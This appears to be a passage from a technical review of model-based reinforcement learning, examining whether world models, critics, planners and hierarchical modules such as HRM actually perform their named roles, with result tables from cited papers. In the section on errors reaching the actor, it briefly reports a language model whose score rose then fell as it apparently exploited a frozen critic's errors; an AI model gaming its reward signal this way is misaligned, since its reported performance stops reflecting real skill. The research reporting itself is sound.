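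Training the actor could distort the world model if the actor's gradient changed the model's parameters, because training could then raise the imagined return simply by making the model predict higher rewards. *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the first Dreamer agent, passed this gradient back through the predicted transitions but kept the model's parameters fixed while the actor learned. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) also kept them fixed in the second version of Dreamer.

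In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues also put a stop-gradient in the actor's loss. Apart from a small bonus for varied actions, the loss is

−sg[(R − v) / S] · log π(a|s)

where R is the imagined return, v is the critic's estimate, S is a scaling factor and sg is the stop-gradient. If an action's imagined return is 5 and the critic expected 3, training makes the action more likely, but it doesn't change how the model arrived at 5.

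The critic is less separate from the world model because it also trains on stored real sequences, and this additional loss can change the world model's codes, according to PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested how much such signals matter on 14 tasks by stopping either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from shaping the codes. They found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients.

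So the actor's gradient can't distort the model to suit the actor, whereas training through the planner did distort the model in the puddle problems. If the model is still a poor simulator, the cause must be something else. The actor may collect too narrow a range of data, the model may have too little capacity, the loss may give very little weight to some important errors, or the agent may not need a better model.

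### New policies in frozen models

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such models separately from their agents. In Pong, the first side to reach 21 points wins, so scores range from −21 to 21. The researchers trained five agents on about two hours of play each. All five follow roughly the same cycle as DreamerV3, but their models differ. For example, DIAMOND predicts the pixels of the next image, while Simulus predicts sequences of discrete symbols.

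They then froze each finished world model and trained a new policy inside it from scratch, using the agent's own learning method. The table shows the average score over 20 real games. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a policy trained in real Pong played inside each frozen model.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model | Example of a failure with the outside policy |
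|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | Ball disappears |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | Player's paddle disappears |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | Ball and paddle interact impossibly |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | Ball reverses direction for no reason |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | Paddle doesn't respond properly to actions |

DreamerV3 lost the fewest points, but only because its original policy was weak. Some failures occurred in several models. When the agents' own policies played instead, the imagined games looked consistent, which suggests that these models work as simulators only on familiar inputs.

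STORM is harder to classify. Its original policy learned from imagined games, which would hardly have worked if the imagined paddle had never responded to actions. The model may have lost that response late in training, or it may still produce it for the moves its own policy makes. Lu and colleagues ran this test only on finished models, so they don't show whether any model was once a better simulator and then drifted. Testing copies saved earlier in training could show this.

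They trained each agent only once, so the exact scores could change a lot in another run. But a drop of at least 15 points in all five agents is unlikely to be chance. They also ran the test on all 26 games of the Atari100K benchmark for every agent except DIAMOND, which needed too much compute. The new policy scored lower than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM.

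These counts don't show how large some of the score differences were. With Simulus, the new policy scored 835 in Q*bert, where the original scored 875, but 0 in Kangaroo, where the original scored 8,220. With STORM, it scored 0 in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns over 10,000. This could happen if the world model ignores actions, because a policy has nothing to learn when every action leads to the same result.

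### Why can a weak model train a strong policy?

Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may serve mainly as a local source of extra data. It generates variations on the agent's recent play, and new real experience keeps correcting it. Suppose the imagined ball vanishes whenever the paddle is at the top of the screen. A policy might learn to stay there, because a vanished ball can't score against it. In ordinary training, the policy would then try this in the real game and lose points, and training on that experience would correct the model. This correction doesn't happen when the model is frozen.

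The idea was tested by freezing each model partway through training while the policy kept learning and playing real games. All runs lasted 1.5 times the normal length. If the idea is right, freezing should lower the final score, and freezing earlier should lower it more.

| When the model was frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
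| At 50% of normal training | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

DreamerV3 clearly needed continued updates to its world model. DIAMOND and TWISTER also did worse without them, but freezing the model earlier did no more harm than freezing it later. Simulus scored higher with a frozen model. The researchers conclude that constant updating explains only part of the gap. Without a measure of the spread between runs, the smaller differences could easily be noise.

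Of the five results, I find STORM's the most informative, or at least the oddest. Its policy still scored 20.0 after the model stopped learning at the end of normal training, but in the earlier test a new policy learned nothing useful from the finished model. Apparently a model can be good enough to maintain a skilled policy without being good enough to train a new one.

### Making errors about small objects count

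The ball failures suggested another cause, which is that the loss gives little weight to small objects, even one that decides the game. If the ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 image, erasing it completely adds no more to the squared pixel error than making every pixel wrong by about 3% of the brightness range.

Lu and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss on the region of the ball, which an image-segmentation program located in each frame:

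ball loss = (sum of squared errors on the ball's pixels) / (number of those pixels)

Dividing the ball loss by the number of pixels in the ball makes it independent of the ball's size. In the example, erasing the ball adds about 0.001 to the ordinary loss, which is averaged over all pixels. A ball loss with a weight of 0.1 adds another 0.1, about a hundred times as much.

The researchers retrained the five models on a fixed set of 100,000 steps of Pong, with three runs for each setting, and trained the same kind of image-based policy inside each model. For each model, they tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and picked the one that gave the best policy. They repeated the experiment on a second dataset, and the last two columns show how the weights chosen on the first dataset performed there.

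| Model | Weight | First dataset, no ball loss | First dataset, ball loss | Second dataset, no ball loss | Second dataset, ball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.1 | −19.2 | −13.4 | −18.6 | −20.2 |
| DIAMOND | 0.01 | −9.6 | −1.0 | −19.7 | −17.4 |
| TWISTER | 1 | −20.3 | −8.3 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Simulus | 0.01 | −16.8 | −5.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| STORM | 0.01 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

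On the first dataset, the ball loss raised the score of every model except STORM by 5.8 to 12 points. Most of that gain disappeared on the second dataset with the same weights. Each of those four models still improved there with at least one of the three weights, but choosing the best of three noisy results makes any method look better than it is. Too high a weight also did harm, as a weight of 1 reduced DIAMOND's score to −20.8 on the first dataset.

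The ball loss didn't help STORM because STORM's paddle doesn't respond properly to actions, and a clearer ball doesn't fix that. For some models, the choice of data mattered at least as much as the ball loss. Without the ball loss, Simulus scored almost 18 points higher on the second dataset than on the first, while DIAMOND scored 10 points lower.

### Better results with broader data

Video models of robots have a similar problem with small details. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes a model that predicted a robot would lift a cup and empty it, but the same actions failed to pick up the cup in a simulator. Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out in *GroundedDream* (2026) that the small area where a gripper touches an object can determine whether a grasp succeeds, yet it has little effect on the pixel loss. The training data can also lead a model to predict success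 too often, because human demonstrations mostly show successes.

Liu and colleagues added a robot policy's own attempts, including failures, to the training data. They also trained a second network to tell predicted sequences from recorded ones with the same actions, and trained the world model to reduce the difference. The chance that the model ranked a successful action sequence above a failed one rose from 71% to 85%. They then froze the model and trained policies inside it, which raised the success rate on four real-robot tasks by 20 percentage points. Using the model without the extra training still raised it by 8 points, so even a flawed simulator can improve a policy that already has some skill.

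The most ambitious positive result comes from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, over a thousand times as much as the Pong agents had. The researchers first trained the world model, then trained a policy to imitate the players and improved it inside the frozen model, without any contact with the real game. In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, the policy made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. Finding a diamond takes people about 24,000 actions, and no earlier agent had done it from recorded data alone.

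A human player also acted inside the model, much like the outside-policy test in Pong. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

Murphy attributes Dreamer 4's success to a more expressive model and to large, diverse data. The design also guards against the model predicting success too readily. The researchers trained the model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play rather than ones chosen for their successes, and they prevented the predictions from depending on which task the policy was pursuing. However, the policy began by imitating people, and a penalty kept it close to that behaviour. The Pong test involved training a new policy from scratch, which is harder, so the two results don't conflict.

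Other evidence also suggests that training data is part of the problem, but not all of it. *DreamSAC* (2026) compared DreamerV3, trained on its own policy's experience, with a model that has physical structure built in and collects data by deliberate exploration. On a task with a swinging two-link arm, DreamerV3's image error after 16 steps was more than ten times as large, though the two systems differed in both model and data. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3 on sequences of random actions and found that it could earn high rewards despite inaccurate predictions. With TD-MPC2, part of the problem was that velocity is hard to estimate from images, and training on a wider range of actions might not fix that.

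### How far ahead can the models predict?

Many uses need only short predictions. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) uses a world model to choose between possible robot actions, so the model only has to rank them correctly. Over ten steps, scores for imagined and real clips correlated at 0.66, which is useful but far from exact. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) reports successful real drone flights with policies trained in a DreamerV3-style model. Some of these flights were guided by imagined sensor readings, but errors grew the longer the drone flew without real readings. In *Tape* (2026), a benchmark of simple worlds whose rules can change, a similar model's error was about four times as large after 16 steps as after one.

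*Neural Motion Simulator* (2025) trained a model of robot motion separately from any policy, and policies then learned certain tasks entirely inside it, without any new real data. The model predicts physical quantities such as positions and speeds, so it doesn't have to infer them from images.

Lu and colleagues kept each agent's own learning procedure, and DreamerV3's imagines only about 15 steps from a real stored moment. The new policy still scored −20.9 in Pong, so the model's errors must have mattered even over such short predictions. Error that builds up over long predictions therefore probably doesn't explain the failure.

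## Do critics estimate value?

A Dreamer agent relies on its critic to estimate all rewards beyond the short sequences it imagines. An inaccurate critic could therefore lead the actor to choose worse actions even if the world model were perfect. The amount of harm depends on how the actor uses the critic's estimate.

### Learning from a bad critic

The safest way to use a critic is as a baseline, a number that training subtracts from the return to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. To improve the actor, training averages

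∇log π(a|s) · (R − b(s))

over the actor's own experience. Here R is the return after action a, b(s) is the baseline, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the actor's parameters to make the action more likely. Because π(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) equals ∇π(a|s), the baseline's average contribution in any state is

E[∇log π(a|s) · b(s)] = b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting any function of the state from the return therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, even if that function estimates value badly.

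Suppose an actor is equally likely to choose an action that returns 10 or one that returns 8, and increasing its single parameter makes the better action more likely. The gradient of log π is then +½ for the better action and −½ for the other.

| Baseline | Update after the better action | Update after the worse action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −4 | +0.5 |
| 9 (the true value) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
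| 100 | −45 | +46 | +0.5 |

The average is the same in every row. With the true value as the baseline, every sample moves the actor in the right direction, but with a baseline of 100, half of them move it far in the wrong direction. An actor with a terrible critic can still learn, but it may need far more samples.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out two limits to this argument. First, the critic's errors cancel on average but not within a finite batch. Second, PPO (proximal policy optimization), the most common algorithm of this kind, reuses each batch for several updates and restricts how far they can change the policy. Errors in the critic can affect where those restrictions apply.

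### Errors that reach the actor

The argument fails if the critic also supplies part of the return. Bootstrapping replaces R with r + γV(s′), so the critic's error about the next state depends on the action. If the critic overrates the state after the worse action by 5, the better action appears to return 10 and the worse one 13. The average update becomes −0.75, so the actor learns to prefer the worse action, and more data won't correct this. In PPO, the setting λ controls the amount of bootstrapping. At λ = 1, PPO uses the real return and the critic serves only as a baseline. At lower values, it relies more on the critic's predictions about later states.

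Some agents for continuous control depend on the critic even more. Their actors change each action in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate, so they move toward actions whose value the critic overestimates. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that nobody has yet explored this approach for language models, whose training uses critics only in the style of PPO. But *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a language model that learned from a frozen critic's estimate as its only reward. In one version, performance rose above that of ordinary PPO and then fell back, as one would expect if the model had begun to exploit the critic's errors.

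### Good fit to the wrong target

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined the critics of simulated walking robots. Each critic learned to match a target built partly from its own earlier estimates. On the states used for training, the critics' error against the real returns was small. On held-out states, they matched their targets closely but were off from the true values by about 50%, so a held-out test of their own loss would not reveal this error.

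Ilyas and colleagues then measured how much the critics reduced noise in the gradient. They compared the critics with a baseline of zero and with a nearly true value function, which they fitted to five million samples from the current policy. The fitted function reduced the noise far more than the critic did. With the usual batch of about 2,000 samples, the critic was only slightly better than zero, but agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward than those trained with one. The researchers don't explain why such a small reduction in noise makes so much difference, and ask whether the critic also helps in some other way.

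*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) found the same problem with self-made targets in language models. The paper measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that the critic predicts. With λ = 0.99, explained variance quickly approached 1, its maximum, while training remained unstable. In a response of 1,000 tokens (word pieces) with a reward only at the end, the real outcome has a weight of 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004, in the first token's target, so nearly all of that target comes from the critic's own predictions. Training became more stable when the critic learned directly from the final reward.

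### Deliberately pessimistic critics

Many critics estimate the value of an action, Q(s, a), and learn from a target that assumes the best next action:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

*Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) explains why this leads to overestimation even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is independently 4 or 6 with equal probability. At least one estimate will be 6 three-quarters of the time, so the maximum averages 5.5. The Bellman update then passes this error to earlier states. An actor that searches for highly rated actions has much the same effect as taking the maximum.

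The standard defence comes from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

If an action is worth 5 and two critics independently estimate its value as either 4 or 6, with equal probability, the lower estimate averages 4.5. With errors of 3 instead of 1, it averages 3.5. The target thus combines expected return with a penalty for disagreement, which steers the actor towards actions with low-variance value estimates. The 2018 paper describes this as a benefit.

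*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) reports that most advanced actor-critic algorithms already used this method by default. Later work, such as *Action Candidate Driven Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (2022), tries to reduce the underestimation it causes. The designer has knowingly given up the literal meaning of the name, because a low estimate does less harm than a high one. Anyone who reads the critic's output as a forecast of reward will still be misled, even though this isn't role drift.

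### Critics of unfinished solutions

When a language model trains on mathematics problems, the state is the problem plus the text written so far. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value is the probability that the model will finish correctly. Researchers can measure this value directly because they can restart the model from any point in a solution.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured the value of each step by sampling 256 continuations from it and counting how many succeeded, with a standard error of at most about 0.03. It then tested the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems. The share of the critic's estimates within 0.05 of the measured value started low and rose to 65% during training. The paper's own method replaces the critic with the average result of nine sampled continuations, and 70%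 to 90% of its estimates were within 0.05.

The critic did much worse at comparing steps. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training, and improved only slightly. Close choices can't fully explain this failure. Many of the choices must have been close, since most steps barely change the probability of success, but sampling still picked the best step with high accuracy. The critic's error also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory there.

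The critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. It was probably this high because problems differ greatly in difficulty. A critic that detects hard problems can predict much of the variation in outcomes without identifying which steps help.

Li and colleagues found evidence for this in a model with 4 billion parameters. As training went on, its critic got better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones, but its estimates varied less within each response. Measured values often changed sharply from one step to the next while the critic's estimates stayed nearly flat. They attribute this partly to the critic's loss, which compares the estimate vₜ at every token with the same final reward R. If v̄ is the average estimate over the response's T tokens, then

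(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the response. Suppose a solution goes wrong halfway, so that its true values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the final answer is wrong. The true values have a loss of 0.41 on this response, while a constant estimate of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

However, this penalty doesn't make flat estimates optimal. Nine out of ten continuations from the states worth 0.9 succeed, and the true values have the lowest expected loss over all continuations. The penalty can therefore do harm only when combined with something else, such as limited data or a critic that can't easily tell neighbouring states apart. Li and colleagues also found that nearby tokens produce very similar gradients, which makes neighbouring states harder to separate.

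### Does joint training cause these errors?

The critic's estimates varied less within responses as the model improved, which looks like role drift, but the early variation may have been mostly noise. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic correctly predicts if the chance of success rises or falls between two points in a solution. At the first checkpoint, the critic was right 50.34% of the time, no better than chance, so it had hardly any skill to lose. By the last checkpoint, its accuracy had dropped to 45.91%.

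That drop could be a sign of drift, but the actor changed too. Its later solutions were different, and the value of a partial solution can change as the actor becomes more skilled. When Wang and colleagues kept the actor fixed and trained only a critic, the critic's accuracy was 50.51%. A critic can therefore fail to track progress without joint training, although joint training may make the failure slightly worse.

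Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, also trained critics with a frozen actor. Their critics ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and they ran each size ten times. All sizes had similar errors, and results varied sharply between runs of the same size. They argue that some value functions require more sequential computation than a network can do in a single pass. Their theory concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't prove that this is true of the value functions for ordinary mathematics solutions.

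The way PPO trains its critic also gives reason to doubt that these errors are learned corrections. The particle filter's motion model came to overestimate noise because the final objective adjusted it directly. A PPO critic is usually a separate network with its own loss, so the actor's reward doesn't favour critic errors that happen to help. Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, which replaces the critic with better estimates, matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer training steps with the larger model and 9 times fewer with a smaller one. If the critic's errors had helped, replacing it should have made the model worse. These are ordinary estimation errors, in critics that either never learned to follow progress within a solution or do so only on familiar text. Joint training can more plausibly change a critic when it shares a loss with another module, as in MuZero, whose loss can bias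 the value estimates if the model is stochastic.

### Repairing the critic or removing it

Some repairs improve the critic's starting point. Designers often initialise the critic from a reward model, so it begins training with another module's role. *VAPO* (2025) identifies this as a mismatch because the two models have different objectives. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) addresses it by training the critic for a while with the policy frozen, and by using real outcomes as the critic's targets.

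Others change what the critic computes or learns from. Qi and colleagues restrict its estimates to the possible range of rewards, since an ordinary critic can predict a success probability above 1. Shan and colleagues have it produce written reasoning before a score, and include the actor's average success rate in its input. Wang and colleagues make the critic add up small changes over the course of a solution. With a fixed actor, this raised its accuracy on rises and falls to only 52.71%, but the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.5% to 45.9%. *EasyPPO* (2026) attributes unstable critics to the handling of overlong responses and to uneven noise in the returns.

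Li and colleagues applied the critic's loss at only three or four widely spaced points in each response. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on the same benchmarks from 37.6% to 45.6%. Choosing three points at random gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so using fewer points isn't enough by itself. An 8-billion-parameter model improved only from 48.5% to 50.5%. Wang and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model but used different training data, and their repaired version scored below Li and colleagues' model trained with ordinary PPO. Gains over PPO evidently depend a lot on the rest of the training setup.

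GRPO (group relative policy optimization) avoids the need for a critic by sampling several responses to the same problem and using their average reward as the baseline. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the baseline is 0.25, so each correct response gets +0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25, before any rescaling. Every token in a response gets the same credit, including the good steps in a failed solution. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, did well without one.

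They compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs. To explain the results, they approximate how closely a gradient estimated from B samples points in the true direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here ν measures noise and c measures how accurate the average estimate's direction is. A critic can lower ν, but bootstrapping from a flawed critic also lowers c. Suppose a critic-based method has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 samples, the critic-based method scores 0.57 and GRPO scores 0.30. With 10,000 samples, GRPO leads by 0.95 to 0.80, because more samples reduce noise but not bias.

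The training runs mostly followed this pattern. For agents that carry out command-line tasks, PPO with 128 samples per update matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. With 2,048 samples, the methods tied. In six of seven settings, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at large batch sizes. In the simulated control tasks, PPO that used its critic only as a baseline did almost exactly as well as PPO that bootstrapped lightly.

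## Does the part called the planner do the planning?

After PPO training, the critic is no longer needed, because the actor picks actions without it. A planner could also be useful mostly during training. MuZero's tree search provides the policy network's training targets and picks moves, both when generating training data and when the finished agent plays.

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero that used search for some of these purposes but not others. Their eight tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go, and three simulated control tasks. Scores in the table are scaled so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

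| Use of tree search | Median of all tasks | Acrobot | Sokoban | Go | Simplified Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy targets only | 68.5 | −0.1 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 67.6 |
| Training data only | 66.7 | 27.7 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 104.9 |
| Both | 90.3 | 32.6 | 88.1 | 55.5 | 96.8 |
| Both, and moves at test time | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A minimal version, whose training targets looked only one step ahead, had a median of 46.7. Searching for both purposes during training nearly doubled that, and searching at test time added less than 10 points. Acrobot and Go were the two clear exceptions. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the score without test-time search was about a third of full MuZero's. In Go, removing test-time search lowered the win rate against a strong amateur-level program from 72% to 40%.

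An agent may need its planner during training even if it can do without it afterward. In Sokoban, the agent scored zero when its policy never learned from the results of a deeper search, but turning off search in the finished agent lowered the score by only about 12 points. Testing only the finished agent could therefore make search seem less important than it was. In most of these tasks, the planner served mainly to improve what the policy learned.

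The search didn't need to be deep to do this. Looking two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did better there. The value network estimates the rewards beyond the end of the tree, so a short search can still take them into account.

Hamrick et al. also ran a swap test on the planner, replacing MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy's guidance. Performance collapsed, even when the search used an exact simulator of the game. He et al. found that the policy keeps MuZero's search where the learned model is more accurate. But an exact simulator has no model errors, so the collapse there probably comes from the value network, which seems to give inaccurate estimates for the results of actions that the policy rarely takes. The planner therefore depends on the policy to avoid those errors, and the policy depends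 on the planner during training.

These results come from agents that mostly faced the same task in training and testing, where a policy can learn to choose the actions that search finds. In new Pac-Man mazes, search with the learned model helped only slightly, although one might expect search to help more in unfamiliar situations. Search with an exact simulator helped somewhat more, but still much less than training on those mazes did.

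### Are a manager's subgoals what helps?

Some agents divide planning between two learned modules. A manager picks a subgoal every few steps, and a worker learns to reach it. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied such agents on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push blocks. Every ten steps, the manager chose a position for the robot to reach. The hierarchical agents did well, while ordinary agents with a single policy made almost no progress.

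One explanation is that choosing positions is easier to learn than choosing joint movements. To test this, the researchers trained an ordinary agent on batches in which 30% of the experience came from the hierarchical agent. With rewards summed over three steps, the ordinary agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on three tasks and slightly worse on the maze. So a single policy could learn these tasks once it had the right experience.

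The researchers then tried to produce such experience without a manager. In one method, control switched at random between a policy trained to earn reward and another trained to reach random positions. In the other, it switched among five policies all trained to earn reward. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. The manager therefore helped mostly by making the robot explore in a more sustained way, which randomly chosen subgoals could often do too.

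The manager's subgoals may still have been sensible, since a sensible plan and a random one could both lead the robot to useful places. Merging the two policies into one network with two outputs consistently made the agents worse, so the division into modules also mattered. The experiments didn't test whether a trained manager helps on new tasks, where its choice of subgoals might matter more.

### A module for slow planning

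The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a module named for planning but no explicit search. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took inspiration from the brain and gave a 27-million-parameter network two parts. The high-level module is for "slow, abstract planning", and the low-level module is for "rapid, detailed computations". Each keeps a state, z_H or z_L, and they update in cycles:

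z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

Here x is the puzzle. After a few cycles, an output layer reads the answer from z_H. This process repeats up to 16 times in an outer loop, with each pass starting from the states the last one produced. After every pass, the training loss scores the answer and a prediction of when to stop, but no term in the loss rewards z_H for holding a plan.

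HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without any tuning, lowered the score by only about 5 points. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

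The outer loop mattered far more than the hierarchy. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) puts the gain from the hierarchy at 3.3 points (35.7% to 39.0%) and the gain from the outer loop at 20 (19% to 39%). As with MuZero's search, much of the benefit came during training. When run for a single pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one.

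*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) tested a model on Sudoku with the high-level module removed and the low-level module doubled from four layers to eight. It performed as well as the original or slightly better, and the run took less than half the time. But the hierarchy's value may depend on the task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared design choices under the same conditions in six domains and found that an explicit hierarchy helped more in some than in others.

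### An answer and its working

Jolicoeur-Martineau offers a simpler account of the two states, in which z_H is the current proposed answer and z_L is the working that leads to the next one. This fits the training, since the output layer takes only z_H as input. In a Sudoku example, applying that layer to z_H gave the solution, while applying it to z_L didn't.

The Tiny Recursive Model follows from this account. It keeps both states but updates them with one small network. The network's input includes the puzzle when it updates the working, but not when it updates the answer. The table shows accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles.

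| Model | Networks | States | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 2 | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, separate networks | 2 | 2 | 82.4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 1 | 2 | 87.4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, one state | 1 | 1 | 71.9% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, seven states | 1 | 7 | 77.6% |

Most of the improvement over HRM is unrelated to the number of modules. HRM computes gradients through only the last update of each state, and doing the same in the Tiny Recursive Model reduced its accuracy to 56.5%. But the last three rows suggest that having two states helps, even if two networks don't.

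Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) offer a reason for this in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*. They used a single state but updated some of its numbers quickly and others slowly, and read the answer only from the slow ones. At its best checkpoint, this model solved 92.1% of the Sudokus, compared with 88.3% for their own version of the Tiny Recursive Model. When every number updated at full speed, the model solved over 99% of the training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles at the end of training. Slow updates therefore seem to help by limiting overfitting. If so, making one part of HRM slow was a good choice, but for a reason that has little to do with planning.

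All these experiments compare different models, so they don't show what the high-level module does in a trained HRM. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) intervened on the states of the published models. On Sudoku, replacing z_H with the z_H from another puzzle shifted the output towards that puzzle's given digits. Freezing z_H early in the run reduced accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing z_L made almost no difference. These results support the view that z_H holds the evolving answer.

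On mazes, the roles looked different. Replacing z_L with the one from another maze, at any step from the fourth onward, reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. Replacing z_H had little effect until the last step. The unfinished route, the closest thing to a plan here, was apparently in z_L, the module meant for detailed computations. Yet setting z_L to zero throughout reduced the share by only 8.5 points, compared with 32.5 for z_H. Perhaps the network can rebuild a missing route from the maze, but a wrong route causes errors. These results come from one trained model per task, so the difference between Sudoku and mazes could also be due to chance differences between training runs.

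The modules may still specialise. *Mimir* (2026) describes a language model with the same kind of hierarchy as HRM. Changing the number of low-level updates after training made the model gradually worse, while changing the number of high-level updates broke it, even when total computation stayed the same. This shows that the model depends on its high-level schedule, but not that the high-level module compares possible actions, as a planner would. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) argues that HRM instead tends to stick with the first stable state it reaches, whether or not that state gives the right answer. Since HRM was trained on answers from the start, it is more likely that its high-level module never learned to plan than that it learned to and later drifted away from planning.

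### Planning without a planner

A network can also plan without a planner module. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no separate world model or search. Its network, called a DRC, has three layers of memory laid out on the same 8 × 8 grid as the puzzle, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move.

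By the researchers' definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained probes to read two things about each square from the agent's memory:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever will
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever will

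The probes did far better than probes that saw only the puzzle. Most read just the 32 numbers that a layer stored for the square in question, so they had little room to work out the answer themselves. Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes predicted its later actions better.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these routes by editing them. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. The table compares how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits and after edits that used random directions of similar size.

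| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits had very uneven effects, and some redirected the agent quite often. The contrast is clearest in the box results from the third layer. The edits marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to fill in the rest, which is hard to explain if the edits merely triggered a few moves. In Rodrigues and Kang's experiments on HRM, however, removing the directions that probes had found had no more effect than removing random ones, although the probes could accurately decode many features of the puzzle.

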